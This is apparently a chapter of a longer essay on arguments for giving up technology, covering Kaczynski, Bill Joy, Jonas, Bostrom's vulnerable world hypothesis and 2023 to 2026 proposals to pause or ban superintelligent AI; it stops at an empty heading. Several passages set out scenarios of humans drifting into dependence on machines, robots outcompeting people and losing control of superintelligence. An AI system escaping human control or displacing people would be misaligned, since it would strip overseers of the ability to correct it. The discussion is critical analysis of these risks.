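Kaczynski expects reform to fail because each new technology looks attractive on its own. Cars seemed to give people freedom without taking anything from those who preferred to walk. Then cities spread out until many people could no longer walk to work or the shops, and drivers had to accept licences, insurance and traffic rules. He argues that people will not give up a technology once they depend on it, so development moves in one direction. Any protection for freedom therefore lasts only until the next useful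 invention weakens it.

Kaczynski applies this reasoning to intelligent machines in a passage that Bill Joy later made famous. If machines come to do everything better than people, he writes, people will either let them make all the decisions or keep control of them. In the first case, he expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, rather than to hand over power deliberately or have the machines seize it. Eventually, he thinks, the decisions needed to run society will be too complicated for humans, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If people keep control, he expects it to belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work.

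He therefore calls for a revolution against the economic and technological basis of society rather than against governments. It might or might not be violent and could take decades. "A small core of deeply committed people" would spread the ideology and increase the strains on industrial society, then bring it down when it was weak enough. To prevent recovery, they would destroy the factories and burn the technical books, as the victors did in Erewhon.

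The passage about intelligent machines does not depend on the rest of the essay, so a reader can reject the idea of the power process and still worry about relying on decisions that nobody understands. An organisation could guard against this by keeping trained staff and practising without the machines, but rivals that avoided the expense would have an advantage. Even so, the passage gives no reason to destroy factories that contain no such machines.

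### What Kaczynski took from his sources

Fleming finds that the archival record does not support commentators' descriptions of Kaczynski as an environmentalist, an anarchist or a right-wing ecologist. Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from Ellul. His concepts of the power process and surrogate activities came from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman, who had studied how animals and people become helpless when nothing they do makes a difference. "Oversocialization", his word for training people too heavily in social rules, seems to come from the French biologist René Dubos. Kaczynski took his idea of wildness from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. He did not hear of the radical group Earth First! until about 1987, after nearly a decade of bombings.

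Kaczynski described Ellul as more an ally than a teacher. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, he told a psychiatrist that he had been delighted to find "someone who is saying what I've already been thinking". But he changed the idea of freedom that was central to Ellul's argument. Ellul considers it nonsense to place freedom in human nature. He thinks people become free only by overcoming what determines them, and he explicitly does not look back to a time when they were free and happy. Kaczynski defines freedom as living by natural human instincts, and he thinks early peoples had it. He added popular biology to Ellul's sociology, which let him present freedom as something people had lost and a revolution could restore.

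In the preface to *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which he published from prison in 2016, Kaczynski complains that people appalled by technology read Ellul's *The Technological Society*, feel better because someone agrees with them, and then do nothing.

### Whether the parts are inseparable

Kaczynski's example of medicine does not prove that a society must accept the bad parts of technology to keep the good ones. A hospital scanner requires electronics, power stations and a rich economy, but not leaded petrol or slot machines. Good and bad products often share an industrial base, and a country can ban one product while keeping that base, much as the framework knitters at Bulwell broke some frames but spared the standard ones.

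Kaczynski himself does not think that all technologies must be kept or lost together. He distinguishes small-scale technology, which a village can maintain without outside help, from technology that depends on large organisations, and he expects only the second kind to disappear.

Kaczynski's account of the car is stronger because when most people adopt a device, they really do change the choices of those who did not want it. But this shows only that one person cannot easily opt out. A city council can run trams and close streets to traffic without abolishing cars. To rule this out, Kaczynski would have to show that collective decisions of this kind always fail or never last. He offers a few general principles of history, but he presents them as rules of thumb and accepts exceptions, so they cannot show this.

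Kaczynski also concedes, in a passage Fleming quotes, that people might some day settle their environmental problems "through a rational, comprehensive plan". He would have wanted to destroy the system even then, because he defines wild nature as whatever is "independent of human management and free of human interference and control". Any plan that works is a form of management, so by his definition no reform could succeed. A reader who wants clean rivers and less anxiety, and doesn't mind some management, has no reason to accept that definition.

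### Overthrowing a system that drives itself

If human decisions do not direct the system, it seems odd to ask people to decide to end it. And if a small, determined group can defeat the system, perhaps a larger group could reform it.

Kaczynski argues that revolution could succeed where reform cannot, because reformers have to hold technology back year after year, while revolutionaries have to win only once. A refrigerator needs factory-made parts and a supply of electricity, so people who had lost the factories could not easily make one again. He points out that after Rome fell, people kept their village crafts but stopped building aqueducts. His position is coherent, since people who cannot control the technological system may still be able to destroy it.

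The answer is weaker if some countries keep their factories. Kaczynski recognised that rivalry between nations drives technology, and that an America without industry might be dominated by "nasty, dictatorial nations like China, Vietnam and North Korea". This did not worry him much, because he thought dictatorships were inefficient and therefore more likely to break down. China's industrial growth since 1995 makes that hard to believe. The rivalry that supposedly makes the system impossible to reform would also give an advantage to whichever country rebuilt first.

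Kaczynski wanted a disciplined minority whose single goal was to destroy the industrial system. Such a group resembles Lenin's party, which Ellul had used as his example of political technique. Anarchists who read the plan called it elitist and authoritarian. A movement efficient enough to succeed would probably have many of the features Kaczynski hated in large organisations.

Another objection is the number of people who would die. Kaczynski wrote that once the industrial system had gone, the world's population "necessarily will decrease", and in 2009 he said he would prefer a world with a thousandth of its present population, or about seven million people. He would therefore accept the loss of nearly everyone alive for a freedom that most of them had not asked for. Moen rejects the conclusion that people should try to end industrialisation, through terrorism if necessary.

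Some opponents of industrial society shared Kaczynski's diagnosis but rejected his methods. Fulano (1996), in *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, recommends preserving "what is perishing" and carefully backing out of the labyrinth that people have helped to build. This approach is far more humane, but it requires people to dismantle the system one part at a time, which is possible only if the parts can be separated.

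No revolution followed the essay. Al-Gharbi (2023) notes that few people read it to the end and that there was little appetite for revolution in the later 1990s. But some of its readers were violent. UnHerd quotes Fleming describing a Mexican terrorist group that began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011. The group and its offshoots have since claimed attacks in several other countries.

### The bet on collapse by 2020

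Someone can believe that technology drives itself and still welcome it. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, has called Kaczynski's essay one of the most astute analyses of technology he has read. According to The Society Pages, Kelly agrees that technology behaves like an organism with its own tendencies but thinks it makes people freer.

In 1995 Kelly interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian of the Luddites who was known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer. Sale had written that society would collapse within a few decades, and Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25-year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* (2021) reports that he was taken aback when Kelly asked him for a date. He settled on 2020. Kelly bet him $1,000 that in that year the world would not be "even close" to a convergence of three disasters. Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, sets out what Sale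 had predicted:

- an economic collapse that left the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless;
- rebellion by the poor within societies, and by poor nations against rich ones;
- environmental catastrophes on a significant scale, such as Australia becoming unlivable because of the ozone hole and much of Africa because of new diseases.

William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both men, held their cheques and ruled on the bet on 31 December 2020. He awarded the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and the warmest year on record. Kelly easily won the economic round because currencies were sound and the Dow Jones share index had recently reached 30,000. Patrick called the conflict between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale. He described the overall result as "a squeaker" but declared Kelly the winner because the bet required all three disasters to converge.

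The terms of the bet contained two conflicting standards. "Convergence" required Sale to be right about everything, but "not even close" meant that Kelly could lose without a full collapse. Kelly later admitted that "close" was a poor choice of word for a bet. Sale refused to accept the decision. *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (Rad Geek, 2021) reproduces an exchange from *Wired* in which Sale argues that the world was much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's, and Kelly calls him a cad.

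Sale's forecast was wrong about the date and badly wrong about money. This is evidence against the expectation that industrial society will soon collapse on its own, but it does not refute Ellul, who predicted that people would get everything they wanted except freedom. Kaczynski also allowed that the system might survive, and he feared this because he thought people would be engineered to fit the system.

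Kelly offered Sale a second bet, double or nothing, that the world would be nowhere near collapse in 2045. Sale did not accept.

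## The argument for renouncing particular dangerous technologies

Some writers share Kaczynski's fear of powerful technologies but think people can keep most of them, including hospitals and telephones, and give up only those that could kill everyone or wreck civilisation. This would sacrifice far less than Kaczynski's revolution, but someone has to know which technologies are dangerous, preferably before anyone builds them. In 1927 an English bishop proposed a halt to research without trying to identify the dangerous technologies.

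### A ten-year holiday for science

In September 1927, while the British Association for the Advancement of Science was meeting in Leeds, the Bishop of Ripon, E. A. Burroughs, preached at the parish church there. "At the risk of being lynched by some of my hearers", he suggested that human happiness outside scientific circles would not necessarily fall if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for, say, ten years. The scientists could spend the time recovering "the lost art of getting on together". According to *Bishop's Hint to Scientists*, a report in an Auckland newspaper, he also thought people could be very happy if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. He was proposing a pause that would have let people keep the technology they already had.

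Burroughs hedged the proposal so heavily that he cannot have expected anyone to adopt it, but he seems to have been sincere about the worry behind it. According to the Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he argued that science was giving people enormous powers faster than they could learn to use them safely. He told the *Evening Standard* afterwards that people could not get on "without a change of mind in man".

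Few of Burroughs's critics answered this. Time's *At Leeds* records that *The New York Times* thought he could "hardly have been serious", and that the physicist Sir Oliver Lodge compared him to his own grandmother, whom trains going at forty miles an hour had alarmed. Keith took the sermon as a bitter attack on his address, although *The Spectator* pointed out that Burroughs had not mentioned Darwinism. In Sun (Auckland)'s *No Rest* (1927), Keith replies that the Church does not realise "we cannot rest. Nothing can rest." Evolution may continue whatever anyone wants, but people can choose to stop laboratory research.

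The Spectator was kinder, calling the idea behind the proposal highly respectable but the proposal itself "not very practical". Burroughs had exempted physiological research, presumably for the sake of medicine. But speakers at the same meeting were discussing hormones such as insulin, which are chemical compounds, and physiologists could not have made much progress in studying them while chemical research was suspended.

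He also proposed stopping whole subjects, which would have halted harmless work along with dangerous work. Physicists identified the neutron in 1932, and researchers in Berlin split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938. A worldwide holiday from 1927 might have delayed the atomic bomb until after the Second World War, but nobody in Leeds could have given that as a reason at the time.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

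In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argues that when forecasts about a technology conflict and humanity's survival is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He called this approach the "heuristics of fear". According to Philopedia's page on the book, he thought the possibility of irreparable harm outweighs speculative promises of progress, but he was not recommending panic.

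Jonas compares bold action to gambling. A man may bet his own money, and he can hardly avoid risking some of other people's interests, but he has no right to stake everything they have. Above all, he may not stake the existence of humanity, which includes unborn people who cannot agree to the bet. Suppose a project has a 99 per cent chance of curing most diseases and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who weighted each outcome by its probability might accept if the benefits were large enough. Jonas would refuse however large they were. Extinction is permanent, whereas people who turn down a benefit can usually have it later.

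Bertrand (2019) opens *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* by citing the scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who credits Jonas with formulating the precautionary principle. Roughly, the principle is that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will come.

Jonas wanted his warnings to turn out wrong. *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to be a Cassandra in reverse, whom people would believe in time. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he writes in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, and he thought it very unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. His objection is fair if people acted on the warning. If they ignored it and no disaster followed, either the alarmist was mistaken or everyone was lucky, and the alarmist still has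 to say which.

A more damaging objection is that his rule also forbids inaction. A government might stop research on viruses because somebody could use it to engineer a plague. But without that research, there might be no vaccine if a natural plague arrived. The worst forecast for stopping is as bad as the worst forecast for continuing, so the rule forbids both.

Jonas's partial answer is that a statesman may risk everything to prevent the greatest evil, but never merely to gain some greater good. This would rule out gambling with human survival for the sake of longer lives or cheaper goods. But when people must choose between two courses that might each end in catastrophe, they have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, and the rule does not help them do that. The rule also needs some threshold of likelihood, since otherwise anyone who can imagine a route to extinction can forbid anything,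 as Butler's professor did when he argued from the mere possibility of conscious machines.

### Joy on self-replication

Bill Joy came to worry about the kind of technology he had spent his career building. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that people would merge with robots and become nearly immortal. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, recalls that a passage about people drifting into dependence on intelligent machines troubled him most. Kaczynski had written the passage, but his name appeared only on the next page.

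Joy calls Kaczynski's bombings murderous and "criminally insane". One of them had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage", and began showing it to friends to see how they reacted when they learned who wrote it. He borrows nothing else from Kaczynski's essay, credits the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life immeasurably, and says he is not a Luddite.

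When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. The professor in Butler's Erewhon had heard the same answer. It comforted neither of them, but Joy did try to say what the danger was.

Bill Joy argues that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the molecular scale) differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he writes, but one robot can become many. If a single device and its copies each copied themselves every hour, there would be more than sixteen million of them after a day. Joy had worked on computer networks, where runaway copying was a familiar nuisance that could at worst disable machines. He feared that in the physical world it could destroy the biosphere.

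He also thought far more people would be able to cause such a disaster. An atomic bomb needs rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons have usually needed large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities. He remarked, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Companies were also developing these technologies for profit in many places at once, whereas governments had mostly developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

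Joy feared that somebody would release a genetically engineered plague, deliberately or by accident. He also feared that robotics would produce a species of intelligent machines that could build improved copies of themselves. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to compete for energy and space, driving up prices until humans could not afford to survive, much as northern mammals displaced South America's marsupials. Joy's fear about nanotechnology was "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicators that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. The engineer Eric Drexler had described this danger in a 1980s book in which he mainly promised cheap abundance.

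Some of these fears are now more plausible than others. Joy thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, was likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. The worry about plagues never depended on such a breakthrough, because living organisms already copy themselves.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy considers two other ways of surviving and rejects both. Some people proposed colonising space quickly, but he asks who would take responsibility for those left behind, and suspects that the colonists would take their problems with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines to act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replies that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as a body's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He believes that defences against the other two technologies would also come too late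 or have side effects as dangerous as the threat.

The remaining option is relinquishment, which Joy would carry out "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model is the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. As he tells it, Americans realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but could then be easily copied by rogue states or terrorists, so the country was safer if nobody developed them.

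Joy admits that countries and companies would have to be able to check that everyone was complying. With nuclear weapons, inspectors could detect tests and measure radioactivity, and governments could more or less separate civilian from military work. But a laboratory that makes medicines may use the same methods as one that makes a plague. This makes a ban harder to verify, so he expects to need something like the inspections designed for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to look at computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for doing so.

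Joy is franker than most advocates of a halt about what people would lose, but he never lists the knowledge he wants them to leave alone. He thinks golden rice, which genetic engineers designed to supply vitamin A, is probably a good thing if they develop it carefully, so he can't mean all genetic engineering. The treaty on biological weapons doesn't settle the question either, because governments gave up a use of biology while biologists went on studying germs. Giving up knowledge means stopping research at an earlier stage, when the same experiment may lead to a cure or a weapon.

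### How much to relinquish

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepts nearly all of Joy's account of the danger and says he often defended it against sceptics, but he asks, "At what level are we to relinquish technology?" Kaczynski would give up all technology, while Joy, as Kurzweil reads him, would give up broad fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil would give up particular designs.

Kurzweil thinks that no one can abandon nanotechnology as a field because it is the result of miniaturisation, which thousands of projects are pursuing for different reasons. He adds that abandoning broad fields would mean telling cancer patients that nobody will develop their treatments. To show how closely the benefits and risks are connected, he quotes an unnamed "observer" on modern medicine and then reveals that the observer is Kaczynski, the same trick that had caught Joy. Kurzweil agrees with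 Kaczynski that the good and bad parts are entangled but disagrees about which outweighs the other.

His own "fine-grained" relinquishment draws on guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. Engineers would not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment, or any replicator that carried its own instructions for copying. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each device would have to get these instructions from a secure central server, so cutting a device off from the server would stop it from multiplying. Living cells carry their instructions with them, so this precaution could make nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in at least one respect.

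Kurzweil warns that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. This is more likely when the work needs little equipment, because a few flasks are easier to hide than a reactor. Joy's argument rests on the new technologies needing little equipment, so the objection is strongest in the cases that frighten him most. But anyone who would defy a ban would also ignore a professional guideline, so Kurzweil has to rely on other measures for such people. He lists regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance.

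Kurzweil takes some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. People once feared that they would destroy the networks, but he puts the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit that computers bring. He admits that computer viruses do not kill people, but argues that this strengthens the example, since people release non-lethal viruses more freely and defend against them less vigorously. But computer users learned to defend themselves by suffering attacks and recovering from them, and nobody can learn that way if the first serious attack is fatal, however hard they would have tried.

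The transhumanist philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, attacks enforcement more directly. He argues that governments failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, and asks how they could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on subtler technologies. He considers voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thinks coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Joy foresaw some loss of privacy but did not say how much coercion he would accept if the oath and the inspections failed.

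Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose what to relinquish. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people can't judge an old invention with hindsight, he argues, they can't judge future ones in advance. This would be a good reply to someone who wanted to ban every invention that did more harm than good, but Joy needs a much easier judgement, since people who are unsure about cars can still be sure that nobody should release a plague.

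### Brown and Duguid on the missing brakes

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at technology. They called this "tunnel vision" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They argued that courts, governments, markets, protest movements and professional bodies change what becomes of an invention, and that inventions change them in turn.

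Brown and Duguid's best example in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) is nuclear power. They recall that in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat every house and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would drive a car. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then. Technical problems, accidents, regulation and protest had held the industry back. Genetically modified food also seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

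Brown and Duguid also question whether self-replication is as autonomous as Joy supposes. Anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Merkle told them that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions. People can also change the environment, as they did by introducing sanitary codes and teaching one another to wash their hands. This is a good reason to doubt gray goo, but it is less reassuring about an engineered germ, which would have billions of suitable hosts. Brown and Duguid accept that releasing one could do grave damage short of destroying humanity.

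Brown and Duguid call warnings such as Joy's "self-unfulfilling prophecies". They say that Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun food, helped to prevent the famine by sounding the alarm. Jonas hoped that warnings would work in this way. But Brown and Duguid's later, longer reply says that Malthus's prediction failed because farmers produced far more and families in industrial cities became smaller. Neither change depended on his warning. The reply does blame him for the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and Brown and Duguid fear that exaggerating today's threats could similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury.

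Their examples support Joy more than they admit. Many of the protesters and regulators who slowed nuclear power wanted to stop it, and they acted because people had warned them, not because society restrains technology automatically. So the examples show that people can hold back a profitable technology, which is what Joy was asking them to do. The protesters and regulators also had years to notice the trouble and respond. Nuclear weapons, unlike household reactors, spread to several countries despite the protests.

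Brown and Duguid relied on a forecast of their own about robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, and reported that experts at a 2000 conference on humanoids had rated the chance of robots displacing people at zero out of five. Computers now converse fluently and write programs, so this reply no longer gives people reason to feel safe, though that does not prove Joy right about a robot species.

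### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would follow if Joy's fear about knowledge were right in even one case. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines inventions as balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. People have drawn many white balls, which do good, and some grey ones, which do both good and harm. They have not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*).

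Bostrom thinks people have avoided black balls mostly by luck. When physicists learned how to release nuclear energy, they did not know that a bomb would require materials that are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would certainly do it. In *Notes*, one reader wonders whether the authorities would then have to get rid of glass, wire or electricity, and what they would do to anyone they caught with glass.

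*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post with extracts from the paper, presents the hypothesis that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts longer than a decade.

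The default condition is roughly the world as it is, and Bostrom picks out three features of it:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another summary, puts "almost everyone" at more than 99 per cent of the population.
- No global body can reliably stop states from harming one another or make them solve shared problems.
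- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The last feature matters because the world's population is so large. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 800 such people, and with an easy enough weapon only one would need to succeed. A black ball could also cause disaster even if nobody wanted to destroy civilisation. It might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or tempt millions of people to each do something slightly harmful. An experiment might also turn out to be disastrous in a way nobody had foreseen.

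If inventions were blind, independent draws from the urn, each with one chance in 10,000 of being a black ball, people would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 of them safely. That chance would keep shrinking with every further draw. In practice, researchers have some idea of what they are looking for, and an earlier invention can make a later one less dangerous, as a vaccine does. Bostrom thinks the evidence does not let anyone be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim to have proved that it contains one.

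Bostrom finds a general halt to technological development very unpromising. It would require people to stop inventing almost everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic. If they did stop, the loss would be so great that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He is more willing to accept limits on particular lines of work, but these cannot be relied on to prevent every "black ball," his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

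Changing the motives of nearly every person on earth seems hopeless, so Bostrom turns to the other features of the default condition. Changing those would require much stronger policing within countries and much stronger government above them. As an example of such policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts "freedom officers" when someone seems to be making a forbidden weapon. The names are ironic, and Bostrom offers the scheme as an extreme illustration, not a policy to adopt now. He still concludes that, if the hypothesis is true, there is a strong reason to want the capacity for near-total surveillance and a world order with one effective authority.

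More had treated coercive enforcement as enough to discredit relinquishment. Bostrom accepts that the enforcement is frightening and asks whether devastation would be worse. Someone could also treat his argument as a reductio ad absurdum, but disliking the conclusion does not show which premise is wrong. The better reply is that the enforcement carries a risk of the same kind as the one it is meant to prevent. As Bostrom recognises, a government that could watch everyone and had no rivals might become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Whether that risk is worth running depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows.

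### Protective technologies first

In 2002 Bostrom suggested a milder policy, differential technological development, and he returns to it in the 2019 paper. It would change the order in which inventions arrive by slowing the technologies that add to the danger and speeding up those that protect against it. Even if somebody will eventually learn to engineer a plague, it matters a great deal whether doctors have a quick way of making vaccines first. Someone who thinks no technology can be suppressed for ever could still agree to this policy.

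The policy also offers an alternative to refusing to develop new technologies. Kurzweil recommended a version of it when he called for technical "immune" responses to new threats, and the broadcast architecture is an attempt to introduce the replicator and its off-switch at the same time.

It is hard to tell which technologies protect people. Joy argued that Drexler's shield would be as deadly as the attack it was meant to stop. He also quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a complete defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that developing it would produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Researchers who want to prepare a vaccine against a new disease may have to find out how a germ could become more dangerous, which an attacker would also want to know. The surveillance Bostrom describes would protect people from lone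 killers but leave them vulnerable to whoever ran it.

Some technologies protect people at first but become less protective with use. Joy's example is antibiotics, which saved many lives but whose overuse bred resistant bacteria. He credits his grandmother, a nurse, with good sense for objecting to taking them unnecessarily.

Sorting protective technologies from dangerous ones can be useful even when it is imperfect. Better ventilation in public buildings would protect people from many germs and offer very little help to anyone trying to spread one. A test that detects an unfamiliar infection early also helps doctors far more than attackers. Sorting is harder when the same knowledge serves both, and researchers who want to go ahead then have a strong incentive to describe their work as defence.

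A single government or charity can pay for better vaccines without anyone else's consent. But to slow a dangerous technology, it needs its rivals to slow down too, and it has to check that they do. This half of differential development is relinquishment on a smaller scale, and anyone who attempts it will need the inspections that Joy described.

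## The argument for pausing or banning advanced AI

Campaigners against advanced artificial intelligence have had to be more specific than Bill Joy, who never listed the knowledge he wanted people to leave alone. Since 2023 they have named particular models, amounts of computing power and kinds of research, and some have drafted laws and a treaty. Most of them want to prevent superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. They disagree about how much current development would have to stop to prevent it, for how long, and what would have to happen before development could resume.

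### The six-month letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories did not object to AI research in general, and people could have kept using GPT-4.

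Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for some twenty years, did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* a week later, he said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for far too little. He expected that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and he thought learning to build one safely might well take decades. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved, and he thought countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

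The laboratories did not agree to a pause, and no government imposed one. The letter also gave no reason to think that six months would be long enough. A pause with a fixed end date can end before the safety work is finished, and most later proposals would instead keep the pause in place until a condition is met.

### Slowing down at the frontier

The mildest current proposal comes from the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) for having the option of a pause. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. "Pacing" here means that developers keep building more capable models, but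 more slowly and under closer inspection.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more powerful systems, and the limits could rise as the safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman think people might lose control of an AI system whose abilities went far beyond what they could understand, even if it acted as they intended.

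OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

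Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. They want common standards because a company that takes more precautions than its rivals falls behind, and they mention that OpenAI paused training in September, which hurt its competitive position. Butler's professor described the same difficulty for a manufacturer who kept his old machines.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, rejects pacing altogether, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He would be right if researchers learned nothing useful in the extra time, since people would then face the same danger a few years later. But supporters of pacing hope that safety research will catch up, and even a modest delay would be worthwhile if it did. If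 the research did not catch up and developers stopped at the thresholds, pacing would become a prohibition. The policy therefore depends heavily on whether a company would stop when its own safeguards were not ready.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people have signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes its call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to Miotti, the signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen,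 a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models, regardless of their capabilities. The 2025 statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so companies could keep improving their models short of that point. However, the prohibition would have no end date, and companies would no longer decide whether to proceed.

The statement is one sentence long and sets no test for either condition. It doesn't specify which body could declare a scientific consensus or what share of scientists would have to agree. The prohibition could last for as long as enough researchers thought superintelligence could never be safe. Some signatories would be content with that, but others may have meant to sign something closer to a pause.

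Public support is easier to measure, although the results depend on the question asked. The institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only about 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who want to wait and people who want a permanent ban, and the institute was campaigning for the statement at the time. The poll is good evidence that few Americans wanted the companies to decide for themselves, but weaker evidence of support for any particular law, because people who like the idea of waiting for proof may not accept what they would have to give up.

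Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that in the November 2026 elections, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Refusing a data centre for these reasons slows the construction of computing power but does not express a view about superintelligence.

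### A halt by treaty

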